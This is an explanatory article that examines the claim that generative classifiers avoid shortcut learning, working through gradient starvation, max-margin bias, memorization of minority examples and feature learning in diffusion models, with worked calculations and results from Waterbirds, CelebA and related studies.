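# Why modeling every input feature might resist gradient starvation and shortcut learning

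## Two ways to train a classifier, and the argument about shortcuts

A classifier is a program that assigns a label to an input, such as the species of a bird in a photograph. Most classifiers today are neural networks. Engineers train them on labelled examples, adjusting the network's parameters in small steps to reduce the loss, a number that measures how wrong the predictions are. A network can reach a low loss and still rely on a pattern that doesn't hold in new data, a problem researchers call shortcut learning. As a remedy, some researchers have proposed training the model to describe the whole input as well as predict its label, so that it can't ignore the parts that matter.

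In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built a dataset called Waterbirds that shows the problem clearly. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds. The task is to tell waterbirds (gulls, pelicans, mallards) from landbirds. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds appear over water and 95% of the landbirds over land, and the rest appear on the opposite background. A classifier could therefore get 95% of the training photographs right using only the background.

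The bird's appearance is the core feature, meaning that its relation to the label also holds on new data. The background is a shortcut, or spurious feature, because it predicts the label in the training data but not reliably elsewhere. Photographs whose background agrees with the label form the majority groups, and the rest form the minority groups. The smallest group, waterbirds on land, has 56 of the 4,795 images, or about 1.2%. On data with the same mix of groups, a classifier could get every waterbird on land wrong and lose only about 1.2 percentage points of average accuracy, so researchers also report worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group the classifier handles worst.

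Average accuracy can be much higher than worst-group accuracy. When Sagawa and colleagues gave a ResNet-50, a standard image network, ordinary training on Waterbirds, it reached 97.3% average accuracy on test images and 60.0% on the worst group. They found a wider gap on CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, where the task was to tell blond hair from dark and the shortcut was gender. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men. Average accuracy was 94.8% and worst-group accuracy was 41.1%, below the 50% expected from random guessing. Both networks had labelled at least 99.9% of the worst group's *training* images correctly, but that accuracy did not carry over to new images from the group.

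### Two losses

These networks are discriminative classifiers. A discriminative classifier outputs p(y|x), the probability of the label y given the input x, and the usual loss for training it is the cross-entropy:

L_disc = −log p(y|x)

Here y is the correct label. The loss is zero when the model gives that label probability 1, and it grows without limit as the probability approaches 0. The photograph affects the loss only through this probability, so modeling what the photograph looks like lowers the loss only if it helps predict the label.

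A generative classifier turns the conditional around. It learns p(x|y), the probability (for continuous inputs, the density) of the entire input given the label, and its loss is the negative log-likelihood:

L_gen = −log p(x|y)

This loss is low when the model, given the label "waterbird", assigns high probability to the waterbird photographs in the training set. Such a model does not output a label directly, but Bayes' rule supplies one:

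p(y|x) = p(y) p(x|y) / Σ p(y′) p(x|y′)

The sum runs over all possible labels y′, and p(y) is how common label y is. If the labels are equally common, p(y) cancels and the prediction is the label under which the input is most probable. Suppose a model gives a photograph a log-probability of −5,000 under "waterbird" and −5,003 under "landbird". Only the difference between them, 3, affects the prediction, so the probability of "waterbird" is 1/(1 + e⁻³), or about 95%.

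Generative classifiers are the older approach in statistics, with roots in Ronald Fisher's discriminant analysis of 1936. By 2001, when Ng and Jordan compared the two approaches in *On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers*, most researchers preferred discriminative ones. Ng and Jordan quote the statistician Vladimir Vapnik's advice to solve the classification problem directly instead of solving a more general problem first, as a generative classifier does when it models p(x|y). For the pair of simple models they studied, the discriminative one had lower error with unlimited data, but the generative one could approach its own error limit with far fewer examples. Their comparison concerned how much data a classifier needs when the test data are like the training data, and did not address shortcuts.

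Classifying photographs and text through p(x|y) was also impractical until good models of p(x|y) existed. An autoregressive model predicts the parts of an input one at a time, each from the label and the earlier parts, and the log-probabilities of those parts add up to log p(x|y). A diffusion model learns to estimate the random noise added to an image. *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Zero-Shot Classifier* (Li, Prabhudesai and colleagues, 2023) uses the negative of the model's average squared error under each label as a stand-in for log p(x|y), so the predicted label is the one with the lowest average error.

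### The argument in five steps

With both losses written down, the case for generative classifiers can be put as a chain.

1. A model can bring the cross-entropy loss close to its minimum with the shortcut alone.
2. Once it has done so, the gradient of that loss fades, and little remains to push the model toward the core feature.
3. A likelihood loss must account for all of x, including the parts that carry the core feature.
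4. So a generative model learns the core feature as well as the shortcut.
5. So a classifier built from that model relies on the core feature, and holds up on data where the shortcut fails.

Step 1 is strictly true only when the shortcut predicts the label perfectly. In a version of Waterbirds with equally many birds of each kind, a model that made the best possible use of the background alone would reduce the average cross-entropy from 0.69 nats (natural-log units), the value for guessing, to about 0.20. Most of the remaining loss comes from the minority examples, which still produce a gradient. The usual reply is that a large network can memorize a few dozen exceptions one by one, which would be consistent with the perfect training scores and poor test scores that Sagawa and colleagues found.

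The fading in step 2 is called gradient starvation. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term, and Pezeshki and colleagues (2020) developed a theory of it in *Gradient Starvation*. According to the theory, examples that the network already gets right using one feature contribute less and less to the gradient, so the network doesn't learn their other features.

Steps 3 and 4 rest on the fact that the bird's pixels are part of the photograph. A model that got them wrong would assign the photograph a lower likelihood, however well it drew the water. But "learns the core feature" helps with classification only if the model learns that some beaks are more common under the label "waterbird" than under "landbird", as well as how to draw a convincing beak.

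Even if it has learned this, step 5 does not follow. The prediction depends on the difference between log p(x|waterbird) and log p(x|landbird), plus a constant for how common the labels are. That difference reflects everything the model has learned to associate with the label, including the background. If bird and background are independent once the label is known, the difference is the sum of a bird term and a background term. For a gull in a bamboo forest, the two terms have opposite signs, so the sign of the difference depends on which term is larger in magnitude. Steps 1 to 4 don't establish which one that is, so a generative model could learn a great deal about birds and still classify by the background. The argument needs a further premise that the core feature's term outweighs the shortcut's when they conflict.

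There is some evidence that models do this. *How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?* (Fathi, Ayar and colleagues, 2026) tests a classifier built from Stable Diffusion 2, a text-to-image diffusion model, using the method of Li, Prabhudesai and colleagues. It compares this classifier with OpenCLIP, a discriminative-style model that matches images to captions. On 20 classes of ordinary photographs, the diffusion classifier scored 91.4% and OpenCLIP scored 97.5%. When the test images had backgrounds altered to clash in color, the diffusion classifier fell to 76.8% and OpenCLIP to 92.0%. With backgrounds that clashed in texture, they fell to 72.4% and 90.1%. Stable Diffusion can draw these objects, so the diffusion classifier's larger drop is probably not due to a failure to learn what they look like.

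Fathi and colleagues blame the scoring rule, which adds up the error over every pixel, because the background usually covers more pixels than the object. Their heatmaps show more error in the background than on the object at every noise level, as long as the image has a background. The heatmaps alone are weaker evidence than they look, because any error that is equal under all the candidate labels cancels when the classifier compares them. The drop in accuracy is stronger evidence. It shows that a model can be good at generating objects and still be poor at ignoring their surroundings. But it doesn't settle the question for a case like Waterbirds, because the diffusion model and OpenCLIP were trained separately, and neither had learned this task from a training set with a known shortcut.

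### Where the argument came from

Criticism of cross-entropy predates the proposal to replace discriminative classifiers. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) showed that they could swap the visible content of almost any image for that of another without changing the network's scores for any of the 1,000 classes. The scores therefore didn't depend on most of what a person would use to tell the classes apart. The researchers attributed this to the loss, which they said gives "no incentive to explain all class-dependent aspects of the input".

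To test the diagnosis, they added shortcuts to MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. In one version the position of a single extra pixel revealed the digit, and in another the background texture did. A ResNet made no errors on the training images. At test time, it misclassified 74% of the digits when the pixel was missing and 88% when the textures were shuffled.

Their remedy used an invertible network rather than a generative classifier. Such a network's computation can be run backwards exactly, so it loses no information about the input. They split its output into a part that predicts the label and a remainder. A second classifier tried to read the label from the remainder, and they trained the main network to make that attempt fail, which pushes everything relevant to the label into the part that makes the prediction. A likelihood term on the remainder helped keep training stable.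 On the version with the extra pixel, this cut the same network's test error from 57% to 35%. The work therefore supports the first two steps of the argument fairly directly. It provides less evidence for the last three, because the network still predicted labels discriminatively and the likelihood term was only one part of the method.

Jörn-Henrik Jacobsen was also a joint first author of the next two papers to take up the idea, and both are cautious about it. In *Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models*, Fetaya, Jacobsen and colleagues (2019) gave an early statement of step 3. They wrote that conditional generative models "cannot discard any information in the input" and so might be harder to fool. They then tested whether this made classification robust, mainly against inputs that an adversary had altered or that blended two classes. The models were robust on MNIST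 but not on CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs. These tests did not measure reliance on shortcuts in the training data, but they were motivated by the same hope.

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), the survey that gathered many such failures under one name, contains most of this argument. It says that cross-entropy encourages networks to stop learning once they have found a simple predictor, and that discriminative learning picks any feature sufficient to tell the classes apart on a given dataset. It also says that learning to generate the data "forces a neural network to model every variation in the training data", but warns in the next sentence that this does not necessarily produce representations useful for other tasks, let alone ones that generalize to a new distribution. Geirhos and colleagues in effect accepted step 3 but declined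 to infer step 5. They looked instead to research on disentanglement, which tries to make a generative model represent each cause of the data separately.

Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025) make the full argument for generative classifiers in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*. They reason that because the objective covers the whole input, these models cannot model only the spurious features and "must eventually model the core features as well". They trained diffusion and autoregressive classifiers from scratch and reported better accuracy under distribution shift than standard discriminative training on all five benchmarks they tried, including Waterbirds and CelebA.

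Li, Kumar and Pathak also recognized that a model can learn both kinds of feature without using them equally. They therefore add a second hypothesis, that generative classifiers have a built-in tendency to give more weight to the features that agree with the label most consistently. They say these are the core features, but that depends on the dataset as well as the model. If the background agreed with the label more consistently than the core features did, the same tendency would favor the shortcut.

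## How cross-entropy training stops once one feature separates the classes

The fading gradient in step 2 follows from a short calculation. Take logistic regression, the simplest discriminative classifier, with two labels coded as y = +1 and y = −1. It multiplies each input feature x_j by a weight w_j and adds up the products. The sum f(x) is its score for the label +1 minus its score for −1. The margin is m = y·f(x), which is positive when the prediction is right. The logistic function s(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)) turns the margin into the probability of the correct label, s(m), so the cross-entropy loss on one example is

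L = −log s(m) = log(1 + e^(−m))

Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to the derivative of this loss. The loss changes with the margin at the rate −s(−m), and the margin changes with w_j at the rate y·x_j. By the chain rule,

∂L/∂w_j = −s(−m) · y · x_j

The factor y·x_j is specific to feature j. The other factor, s(−m), is the probability the model still gives to the wrong label. It is the same for every weight and depends only on the margin, whichever feature produced it. It equals 0.5 at a margin of 0, 0.047 at a margin of 3 and 0.0025 at a margin of 6. If the background alone has given a photograph a margin of 6, that photograph's gradient for the bird weights is about 200 times smaller than it was at the start. The same holds in a deep network, where the derivative of the score with respect to a parameter replaces x_j.

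### Two features sharing one margin

Suppose every training example has a shortcut equal to 5y and a core feature equal to y, so both predict the label y perfectly. During training, the shortcut's weight grows at the rate 5·s(−m) and the core feature's weight at the rate s(−m). If both weights start at zero, the shortcut's weight is always five times the core weight. The margin m is 5 times the shortcut's weight plus the core weight, or 26 times the core weight, so the core feature supplies 1/26 of the margin, about 4%.

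The table shows the example's progress during training. Time is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate (the step size), assuming small steps.

| Margin | Probability of the wrong label | Shortcut weight | Core weight | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.047 | 0.58 | 0.12 | 0.85 |
| 6 | 0.0025 | 1.15 | 0.23 | 15.7 |
| 12 | 0.000006 | 2.31 | 0.46 | 6,260 |

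Raising the margin from 6 to 12 takes about 400 times as long as reaching 6. With the shortcut present, the core feature's weight reaches 0.23 by time 15.7, compared with about 2.6 if it had been the only feature. At that point, on a new example where the shortcut has the wrong sign, the model has a margin of about −5.5 and gives the correct label a probability of 0.4%.

In this example, the error comes from the 5-to-1 ratio, which determines the predicted label when the features conflict. The fading gradient explains only why the core weight is small. The ratio itself comes from the sizes of the features and would be the same under any loss that depends only on the margin, so a loss whose gradient never faded would produce the same mistake. Fading matters more when something in the data, such as minority examples, could later correct the ratio but does so too slowly.

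### Gradient starvation

In *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*, the paper that named the effect, Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues studied features that differ in frequency instead of size. In their setup, every example of a class contains one feature and only a fraction contain a second. Neither feature appears in the other class, so either one is enough to identify the class. They proved that when a small network becomes confident about every training example in the class, there is a limit on how confident it can be about an input with only the rarer feature. If that feature appears in 10% of the class and training stops at 99.99% confidence, the network gives such an input at most a 72% probability of belonging to the class. The proof assumes, among other things, that the network's hidden units respond to separate classes from the start of training.

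They also tried it on photographs of cats and dogs. They brightened the dog pictures, darkened the cat pictures, and trained a standard deep network on them. It classified 100% of the altered test images correctly but only 43.2% of the untouched ones, which is worse than guessing. The network had clearly relied on brightness. But brightness was both easy to learn and perfectly predictive, much like the shortcut in the example above, so this test doesn't show how much of the failure was due to fading and how much to a strong cue that was there from the first step.

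*Gradient Starvation* gives a more formal account, for a linearized network. This is an approximation that becomes accurate as a network's layers grow very wide, because training then barely changes how the output responds to each parameter. The outputs become a fixed matrix times the parameters:

ŷ = Φ₀θ

Each row of Φ₀ lists the derivatives of the network's output on one training example with respect to every parameter. The vector θ is the change in the parameters since the start of training. Pezeshki and colleagues multiply each row by the example's label and take the singular value decomposition of the result, YΦ₀ = USVᵀ. This gives a set of perpendicular directions, which they call features. The singular value s_j is the strength of feature j, and column j of U shows how much of that feature each example contains. The network's response to feature j, z_j, is s_j times the distance the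 parameters have moved in that direction. An example's margin is the sum of these responses, each weighted by how much of the feature the example contains.

The loss is cross-entropy plus weight decay, a penalty of (λ/2)‖θ‖² on large parameters, which gives training a definite end point. At that point the response to feature j is

z_j* = (s_j²/λ) Σ_i U_ij α_i

where α_i = s(−m_i) is the same fading factor as before, for example i. Feature 1 starves feature 2 if making feature 1 stronger lowers the final response to feature 2, that is, if dz₂*/d(s₁²) < 0. (The definition as printed has the same feature in both places, apparently a slip, since the theorem that follows has two different ones.)

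Theorem 2 of the paper by Pezeshki and colleagues proves that strengthening feature 1 lowers z₂*, the final response to feature 2. Its main assumptions are a linearized network, two classes, two features that overlap slightly in the training examples, weight decay that is small compared with the features' strengths, and a feature 1 that is already stronger than feature 2. In a simple case, one training example is made almost entirely of feature 1, and another is made almost entirely of feature 2 with a trace of feature 1. If feature 1 gets stronger, the trace adds to the second example's margin, so that example's fading factor α drops and the sum that supports z₂* shrinks. The first example has the opposite effect, which is weaker here but would be the stronger one if feature 1 were weaker than feature 2. In a numerical check with two data points, the final response to the first feature rose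 and the response to the second fell when Pezeshki and colleagues held the second feature's strength at 2 and raised the first's from 2 to 6.

The theorem is narrower than the name "gradient starvation" suggests. It compares the end points of training on different datasets and, as *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) points out, doesn't explicitly show gradients diminishing during training. It shows that the weaker response falls, but not that it falls to zero. Its features are directions in a matrix of derivatives, which may not match anything a person would call a beak or a background.

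The same paper also gives an example in which the data are points in a plane that form two interlocking crescents, one for each class. When no straight line could separate the crescents, a two-layer network with 500 hidden units learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. Pezeshki and colleagues then shifted the points slightly to open a gap of 0.1 between the classes. The network now learned a nearly straight boundary that used only the horizontal coordinate and passed very close to the data. The vertical coordinate was as informative as before, but the loss could get close to zero without it. A penalty on large scores, which they call spectral decoupling, restored the curved boundary, while longer training, weight decay, dropout, batch normalization and the Adam optimizer did not.

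### The direction training approaches in the long run

Without weight decay, the cross-entropy loss on separable data has no minimum. If a linear classifier's weights classify every training example correctly, doubling them doubles every margin and lowers the loss, so the weights keep growing during training. But their direction, meaning the ratios between them, can converge, and the classes the classifier predicts depend only on that direction.

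*The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) shows that, for a linear classifier, gradient descent approaches the max-margin solution, the direction that makes the smallest margin as large as possible for weights of a given length. Equivalently, this is the direction of the shortest weight vector that gives every training example a margin of at least 1. This happens because the fading factor s(−m) is close to e^(−m) for large margins, so as the weights grow, the examples with the smallest margins come to dominate the gradient, and they alone determine the final direction.

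The weight vector approaches its final direction very slowly. After t steps, the loss has fallen roughly as 1/t, but the distance to that direction usually shrinks only as 1/log t. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes late training as mostly lengthening the weight vector while slowly rotating it.

When the shortcut is 5y and the core feature is y, the max-margin direction has the same 5-to-1 ratio that training starts with, so more training would never raise the core feature's share above 1/26. Exceptions to the shortcut can change the max-margin direction. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) studied the simplest such case in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*. The core feature always equals y, and the shortcut agrees with the label in a fraction p of the examples and has the opposite sign in the rest. The data then has only four distinct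 points, and the max-margin solution ignores the shortcut completely, however rare the exceptions are.

Gradient descent still takes a very long time to get there. Say the core feature contributes c to every margin, and the shortcut adds a to the margins of the majority and subtracts a from those of the minority. With the exponential loss e^(−m), which behaves like cross-entropy at large margins, the average loss is

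p·e^(−c−a) + (1 − p)·e^(−c+a)

The gradient on the shortcut's weight a is zero when a = ½ ln(p/(1 − p)), whatever the core feature's weight c is. For a shortcut that agrees with the label 95% of the time, as in Waterbirds, that value is 1.47. So the model never unlearns the shortcut. Its weight levels off while c keeps growing, but c grows only as the logarithm of training time. For the shortcut's contribution to fall to a tenth of the core feature's, c has to reach about 14.7, and each further unit of c takes about 2.7 times as long as the one before. Nagarajan and colleagues proved a general version, in which the shortcut's relative contribution shrinks as 1/ln t, and more slowly for stronger correlations. They call the cause a statistical skew.

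One experiment tested this on neural networks by giving one copy of each training image a shortcut that matched its label and another copy a shortcut that contradicted it. The matching images were then duplicated until they outnumbered the others ten to one. Duplicating an example doesn't move any point, so the max-margin solution stays the same. But networks trained on the unbalanced set relied more on the shortcut than networks trained on the balanced set, both for digits and for small color photographs. The difference must come from the path training takes, since the two sets contain the same distinct images.

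### Why the final solution can use the shortcut anyway

The four-point dataset is unusually favorable to the core feature because one weight on it gives every example the same margin. Real core features have easy and hard cases. In experiments on digits and photographs, Nagarajan and colleagues found that the weight vector needed to separate the classes by a margin of 1 gets longer as the training set grows, perhaps because larger sets contain more hard cases.

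A method that ends up with the shortest possible weights therefore tends to use the shortcut. Fitting every example with the core feature alone takes a long weight vector. A much shorter one is enough if some weight on the shortcut handles most of the majority and the core feature is used to fit the few minority examples. Nagarajan and colleagues bound the max-margin weight on a shortcut with values of ±1. Let r be the length of the core weights needed for the minority alone, divided by the length needed for all the data. The shortcut's weight is then at least 1 − 2√r and at most 1/r − 1. If r is 0.01, the weight is at least 0.8, so flipping the shortcut lowers a margin by at least 1.6, which is enough to misclassify an example with a margin of 1. If r is 1, the weight is zero or below. Nagarajan and colleagues call this cause a geometric skew, and it applies even though the core feature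 predicts every label perfectly.

Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) reached the same conclusion by studying memorization in *Don't blame Dataset Shift!*. They trained logistic regression on 1,000 examples, whose inputs contained a core feature equal to the label y, a shortcut ten times as large that matched the label 90% of the time, and 298 coordinates of random noise. After 50,000 passes through the data, training loss was around 10⁻⁹ and training accuracy was 100%, but accuracy was below 40% on test data where the shortcut matched the label only 10% of the time.

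The noise makes this possible. With hundreds of noise coordinates, each training example has a nearly unique pattern, and the classifier can use those patterns to correct the minority examples one by one while using the shortcut to classify the rest. These corrections don't carry over to new examples. Without the noise, only the four-point dataset remains, and its max-margin solution ignores the shortcut. Puli and colleagues proved that with few enough minority examples, enough noise coordinates and a large enough shortcut, the max-margin solution relies more on the shortcut than on the core feature. This can happen even when the model has fewer weights than training examples, as in their experiment. They also proved that in that case a classifier with exactly the same margin on every example must use the core feature alone, and they propose losses that encourage equal margins.

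Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) had already made the memorization argument for a noisy core feature in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*. A model that uses the shortcut has to memorize the minority examples, while one that uses the core feature has to memorize every example for which that feature is misleading. When the minority is small enough, the shortcut requires less memorization and therefore a smaller weight norm. They proved that, with enough noise features to memorize with, the max-margin classifier then gets at least two-thirds of the worst group wrong. This result is less surprising than the other two because the core feature is imperfect here. The theorem also requires the majority to make up at least 2,000 of every 2,001 examples.

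Their experiments suggest that the effect also occurs at milder imbalances. On the hair-color task from CelebA, the smallest network they trained misclassified 25.6% of the worst group, while networks large enough to fit every training image misclassified more than 60%, even though the training loss gave extra weight to the minority groups. Reweighting can't change the max-margin solution, which depends on the positions of the training points, not their weights. Removing majority images until all groups were the same size does change it, and reduced a large network's worst-group error to 15.1% using only 3.4% of the data.

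Li and colleagues draw on both claims from this work to argue for generative classifiers. The first is that the gradient on majority examples fades, and the second is that the model overfits minority examples. These are separate problems that call for different remedies.

### Slow, halted or biased

A network that neglects its core feature may be learning it slowly. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss never reaches zero, and in the four-point dataset the core feature eventually outweighs the shortcut, so longer training would help but would take impractically long. With weight decay, learning can stop completely, because the penalty's gradient eventually cancels the shrinking gradient of the loss. Theorem 2 of *Gradient Starvation* describes such an equilibrium. In the data of Puli and colleagues, training approaches a solution that is itself biased toward the shortcut, so the problem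 is neither slow learning nor a halt, and more training moves the model closer to the wrong solution.

Only the slow case comes from shrinking gradients, and it is where a loss that keeps providing a gradient for every feature would most obviously help. Correcting a biased solution would require a loss that favors different final weights, which a steady gradient doesn't guarantee.

Gradient starvation does harm when the test data differ from the training data, but it can help when new data share the dominant feature. A network that ignores weaker features then has fewer chances to fit chance patterns in the training set, and Pezeshki and colleagues suggest that this may be part of why neural networks generalize well. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves a related trade-off, implying that relying on a spurious feature can improve predictions on data like the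 training data.

### Recent theory

Much of the theory above concerns linear models. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) extends it to a two-layer network trained on small random batches of fresh data. Inputs are strings of +1s and −1s. The label depends on whether the first two entries differ, which is the core feature, so neither entry is informative alone. The third entry is a shortcut that equals the label in the majority of examples but not in the minority. The network learns the shortcut first, and exponentially fast. Large margins on the majority then slow all further learning, and the core feature stays suppressed. After about as much training as the network would need to learn the core feature without the shortcut, accuracy approaches 100% on the majority and 0% on the minority.

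This is the clearest confirmation so far that starvation happens in a network that learns its own features. But the proof requires the minority's share of the data to shrink toward zero as the inputs get longer. When LaBonte and Muthukumar kept that share fixed, they found preliminary evidence that the network eventually learns the core feature, in a separate group of units, without forgetting the shortcut. In that case, starvation seems to delay learning the core feature rather than prevent it permanently.

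*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) proves that the shortcut gets a head start in linearized networks only if its strength, discounted for how often it fails, exceeds the core feature's strength. The four-point dataset behaves the same way, since the gradient on the shortcut at the first step is the shortcut's size multiplied by 2p − 1.

*When Data Imbalance Helps* (Chou and Hoang, 2026) presents a more direct challenge, arguing that the fading of the majority's gradient can help a network learn the core feature. Once the shortcut fits the majority, those examples contribute little to the gradient, and the minority examples that the shortcut gets wrong dominate it. Chou and Hoang trained small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, to tell whether the sum of five integers is odd or even. The shortcut was whether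 the largest of the five is odd or even. When the shortcut agreed with the label in 90% of training examples, the minority's gradient was roughly 9 to 17 times as large as the majority's at the end of training. Of 30 two-layer models trained from different random starting points, 77% learned the true rule, measured by perfect accuracy on examples where the shortcut was wrong, compared with none when agreement was 50%.

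One-layer models, by contrast, succeeded less often as agreement rose, from 33% at 50% agreement to none at 90%. Their minority gradient was also about 9 times as large, so a large minority gradient isn't enough if the network can't easily represent the rule. At 50% agreement, the largest number carries no information about the label, so there is no shortcut to resist, and the larger models' failures there show how hard the sum rule is to learn from such data. In a three-class version, 93% of two-layer models succeeded when the shortcut agreed with the label *less* often than chance, so imbalance in either direction may simply make the rule easier to find. Chou and Hoang describe their evidence for the mechanism as correlational.

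Soudry and colleagues noted that their max-margin result is specific to gradient descent and that adaptive optimizers such as Adam change the outcome. In *The Rich and the Simple* (2025), a three-layer network trained on synthetic data relied more on a complex core feature when trained with Adam, but relied heavily on a simple spurious one when trained with stochastic gradient descent (SGD, which uses a random batch of examples at each step). Adam made no such difference on the two crescents, so its advantage probably depends on the data.

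The problem also occurs with squared error, the squared difference between the score and a target value. Its gradient reaches zero when the score equals the target, whichever feature produced that score. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (Li, Gai and Zhang, 2026) analyzes networks trained with this loss. In its experiments on colored digits, the network learns the color early and the shape of the digit later, and smaller batches reduce its reliance on color. Its theory, which assumes that separate parts of the network handle the two features, also predicts that training on the full dataset at every step favors the shortcut and that small batches favor the core feature.

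## Why a likelihood loss keeps pushing on every feature

In logistic regression, every weight's gradient contains the same fading factor, because the loss depends on the input only through the margin. A likelihood loss has a different structure. The simplest example is a generative model that treats the features as independent Gaussian variables once the label is known. If feature j has mean μ_yj under label y and variance σ_j², the negative log-likelihood of an input is

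L_gen = Σ_j [ (x_j − μ_yj)² / (2σ_j²) + ½ log(2πσ_j²) ]

Each feature adds its own term to the sum, so the gradient for a mean involves only that feature:

∂L_gen/∂μ_yj = −(x_j − μ_yj) / σ_j²

The numerator is the model's error on feature j. The expression doesn't depend on how well the model fits the other features or on whether it already predicts the label correctly.

Take the earlier example again, with a shortcut equal to 5y and a core feature equal to y. Fix both variances at 1, and let the model's means be a₁·y for the shortcut and a₂·y for the core feature, both starting from zero. With small steps, gradient descent gives

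a₁ = 5(1 − e^(−t)) and a₂ = 1 − e^(−t)

where t is training time, measured as before. At time 0.85, when logistic regression had reached a margin of 3, both means have covered 57% of the distance to their targets. By time 3 they have covered 95%. Removing the shortcut from the data would not change a₂ at any point. In logistic regression, by contrast, the shortcut kept the core weight far below what it would have reached alone.

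The likelihood gradients shrink too, but each one shrinks only as the model's mean for that feature approaches the true mean. The model learns the features at the same speed here because their variances are equal. A core feature with a variance of 25 would take 25 times as long to learn, with or without the shortcut.

The generative classifier gives the shortcut five times the weight of the core feature, even when it learns both equally fast. Once both means are right, the log-odds of the label +1 are 2(5x₁ + x₂), the same 5-to-1 ratio as in logistic regression. If the shortcut is −5 and the core feature is +1, the log-odds are −48, so the classifier gives the wrong label a probability of almost 1. Separate gradients therefore support step 4, that the model learns the core feature, but not step 5.

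### What ties the features back together

The gradients are this separate only because the model treats the features as independent. If it also allows for correlations within a class, it needs a full covariance matrix Σ, and the gradient for the vector of means becomes −Σ⁻¹(x − μ_y). Each mean's gradient can then depend on the errors in other features. If the model in the example assumes a correlation of 0.5 between the two features, the errors start at 5 and 1, and the core mean initially moves at a rate of (1 − 0.5 × 5)/(1 − 0.5²) = −2, away from its target. It falls to about −0.41, returns to zero at about time 1.5 and only then approaches 1. A large error on the shortcut can therefore delay learning about the core feature but can't prevent it, because this gradient is zero only when every mean is right.

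Learned variances can cause more lasting trouble. The gradient on a feature's mean is the error divided by the variance, so a high predicted variance weakens it. Seitzer, Tavakoli and colleagues (2022) studied this problem in *On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks*, using networks that predict the mean and variance of some other quantity from an input. When such a network fits an example badly, it raises the predicted variance to match the squared error. The gradient on the mean is then roughly the error divided by its square, so the worst-fitted examples have the weakest gradients.

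In a demonstration by Seitzer and colleagues, a network had to learn a sine wave with very little noise. Trained with the Gaussian likelihood, it still missed part of the curve after 10 million updates. With squared error, it reached the best possible fit in about 100,000 updates. In another test, on predicting how objects move, the likelihood-trained network largely ignored a fraction of the examples by predicting high uncertainty for them. Seitzer and colleagues found that these were the most important examples, where the objects interacted.

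The true mean still minimizes the loss in these cases, so the failure comes from training, not from the objective. These were regression models, but a generative classifier with learned variances could fail the same way, by treating a core feature that is hard to model as noise. Diffusion models trained with plain squared error avoid this problem because their loss doesn't divide errors by a learned variance.

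They do not avoid the coupling that comes from shared weights. The losses of diffusion and autoregressive models are still sums over pixels or parts of the input, but one network produces all the predictions. For a Gaussian model whose means come from a network with parameters θ, the gradient is

∂L_gen/∂θ = −Σ_j [(x_j − μ_yj) / σ_j²] · ∂μ_yj/∂θ

This sum can be zero even when the individual errors are not. That happens if every change that would improve the model's predictions of the bird would worsen its predictions of the background by as much, which is more likely in a network too small to model both. The separate gradients in the simple Gaussian model therefore suggest what a neural network might do, but don't prove that it will.

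### Denoising and classification on the same data

A theory that covers networks comes from Han, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On the Feature Learning in Diffusion Models*. They compared a small diffusion model with a small classifier trained on the same data. Each input consists of two patches, which are vectors of length d. The first patch contains the signal, which is one of two fixed, perpendicular vectors of equal length, depending on the label. The second contains Gaussian noise ξ, drawn afresh for each example and unrelated to the label. The signal-to-noise ratio is

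SNR = ‖μ‖ / (σ_ξ√d)

which is the length of the signal vector divided by the typical length of the noise. A classifier can fit n training examples either by detecting the signal or by memorizing each example's noise. Only the signal helps on new data.

Both networks have two layers, and each hidden unit r squares the inner product of its weight vector w_r with a patch. The classifier adds up these squares for the units assigned to one class and subtracts those for the other class, and it trains on the logistic loss. The diffusion network turns each square back into a vector by multiplying it by w_r:

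f(x) = (1/√m) Σ_r ⟨w_r, x⟩² w_r

Here m is the number of units. Like other diffusion models, this one is trained to predict the noise added to its input, with squared error as the loss. Han and colleagues measure signal learning in both networks by the size of ⟨w_r, μ⟩ and noise learning by the size of ⟨w_r, ξ_i⟩, where ξ_i is the noise patch of training example i.

Their Theorem 3.1 says that the diffusion model's training path contains a stationary point, where the gradient is zero, at which

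signal learning / noise learning = Θ(n·SNR²)

Θ means "equal up to constant factors". By Theorem 3.2, the classifier switches sharply between learning the signal and memorizing noise. It reaches a training loss of 0.1 or less by learning the signal if n·SNR² is above a certain constant, and by memorizing noise if n·SNR² is below a smaller constant. In each case, it learns a negligible amount of the other. So when n·SNR² is around 1, the diffusion model learns both to a similar degree, while a modest change in the data can switch the classifier from one to the other.

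The difference arises early in training. In the classifier, each inner product grows exponentially, in proportion to its current size, while in the diffusion model each grows by a roughly constant amount per step. Suppose the signal's growth rate is twice the noise's. By the time the classifier's inner product with the signal has grown 10,000-fold, its inner product with the noise has grown only 100-fold. In the diffusion model, the signal's gain stays at twice the noise's.

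This mechanism differs somewhat from gradient starvation, because the classifier's fading factor is still above a fixed constant while one feature outgrows the other. Fading matters only afterwards, when the loss converges and the gap remains. The result also doesn't isolate the effect of the loss, because the architectures differ too. The classifier's second layer is fixed, while the diffusion model's second layer reuses the weights of the first, and this difference affects how the inner products grow.

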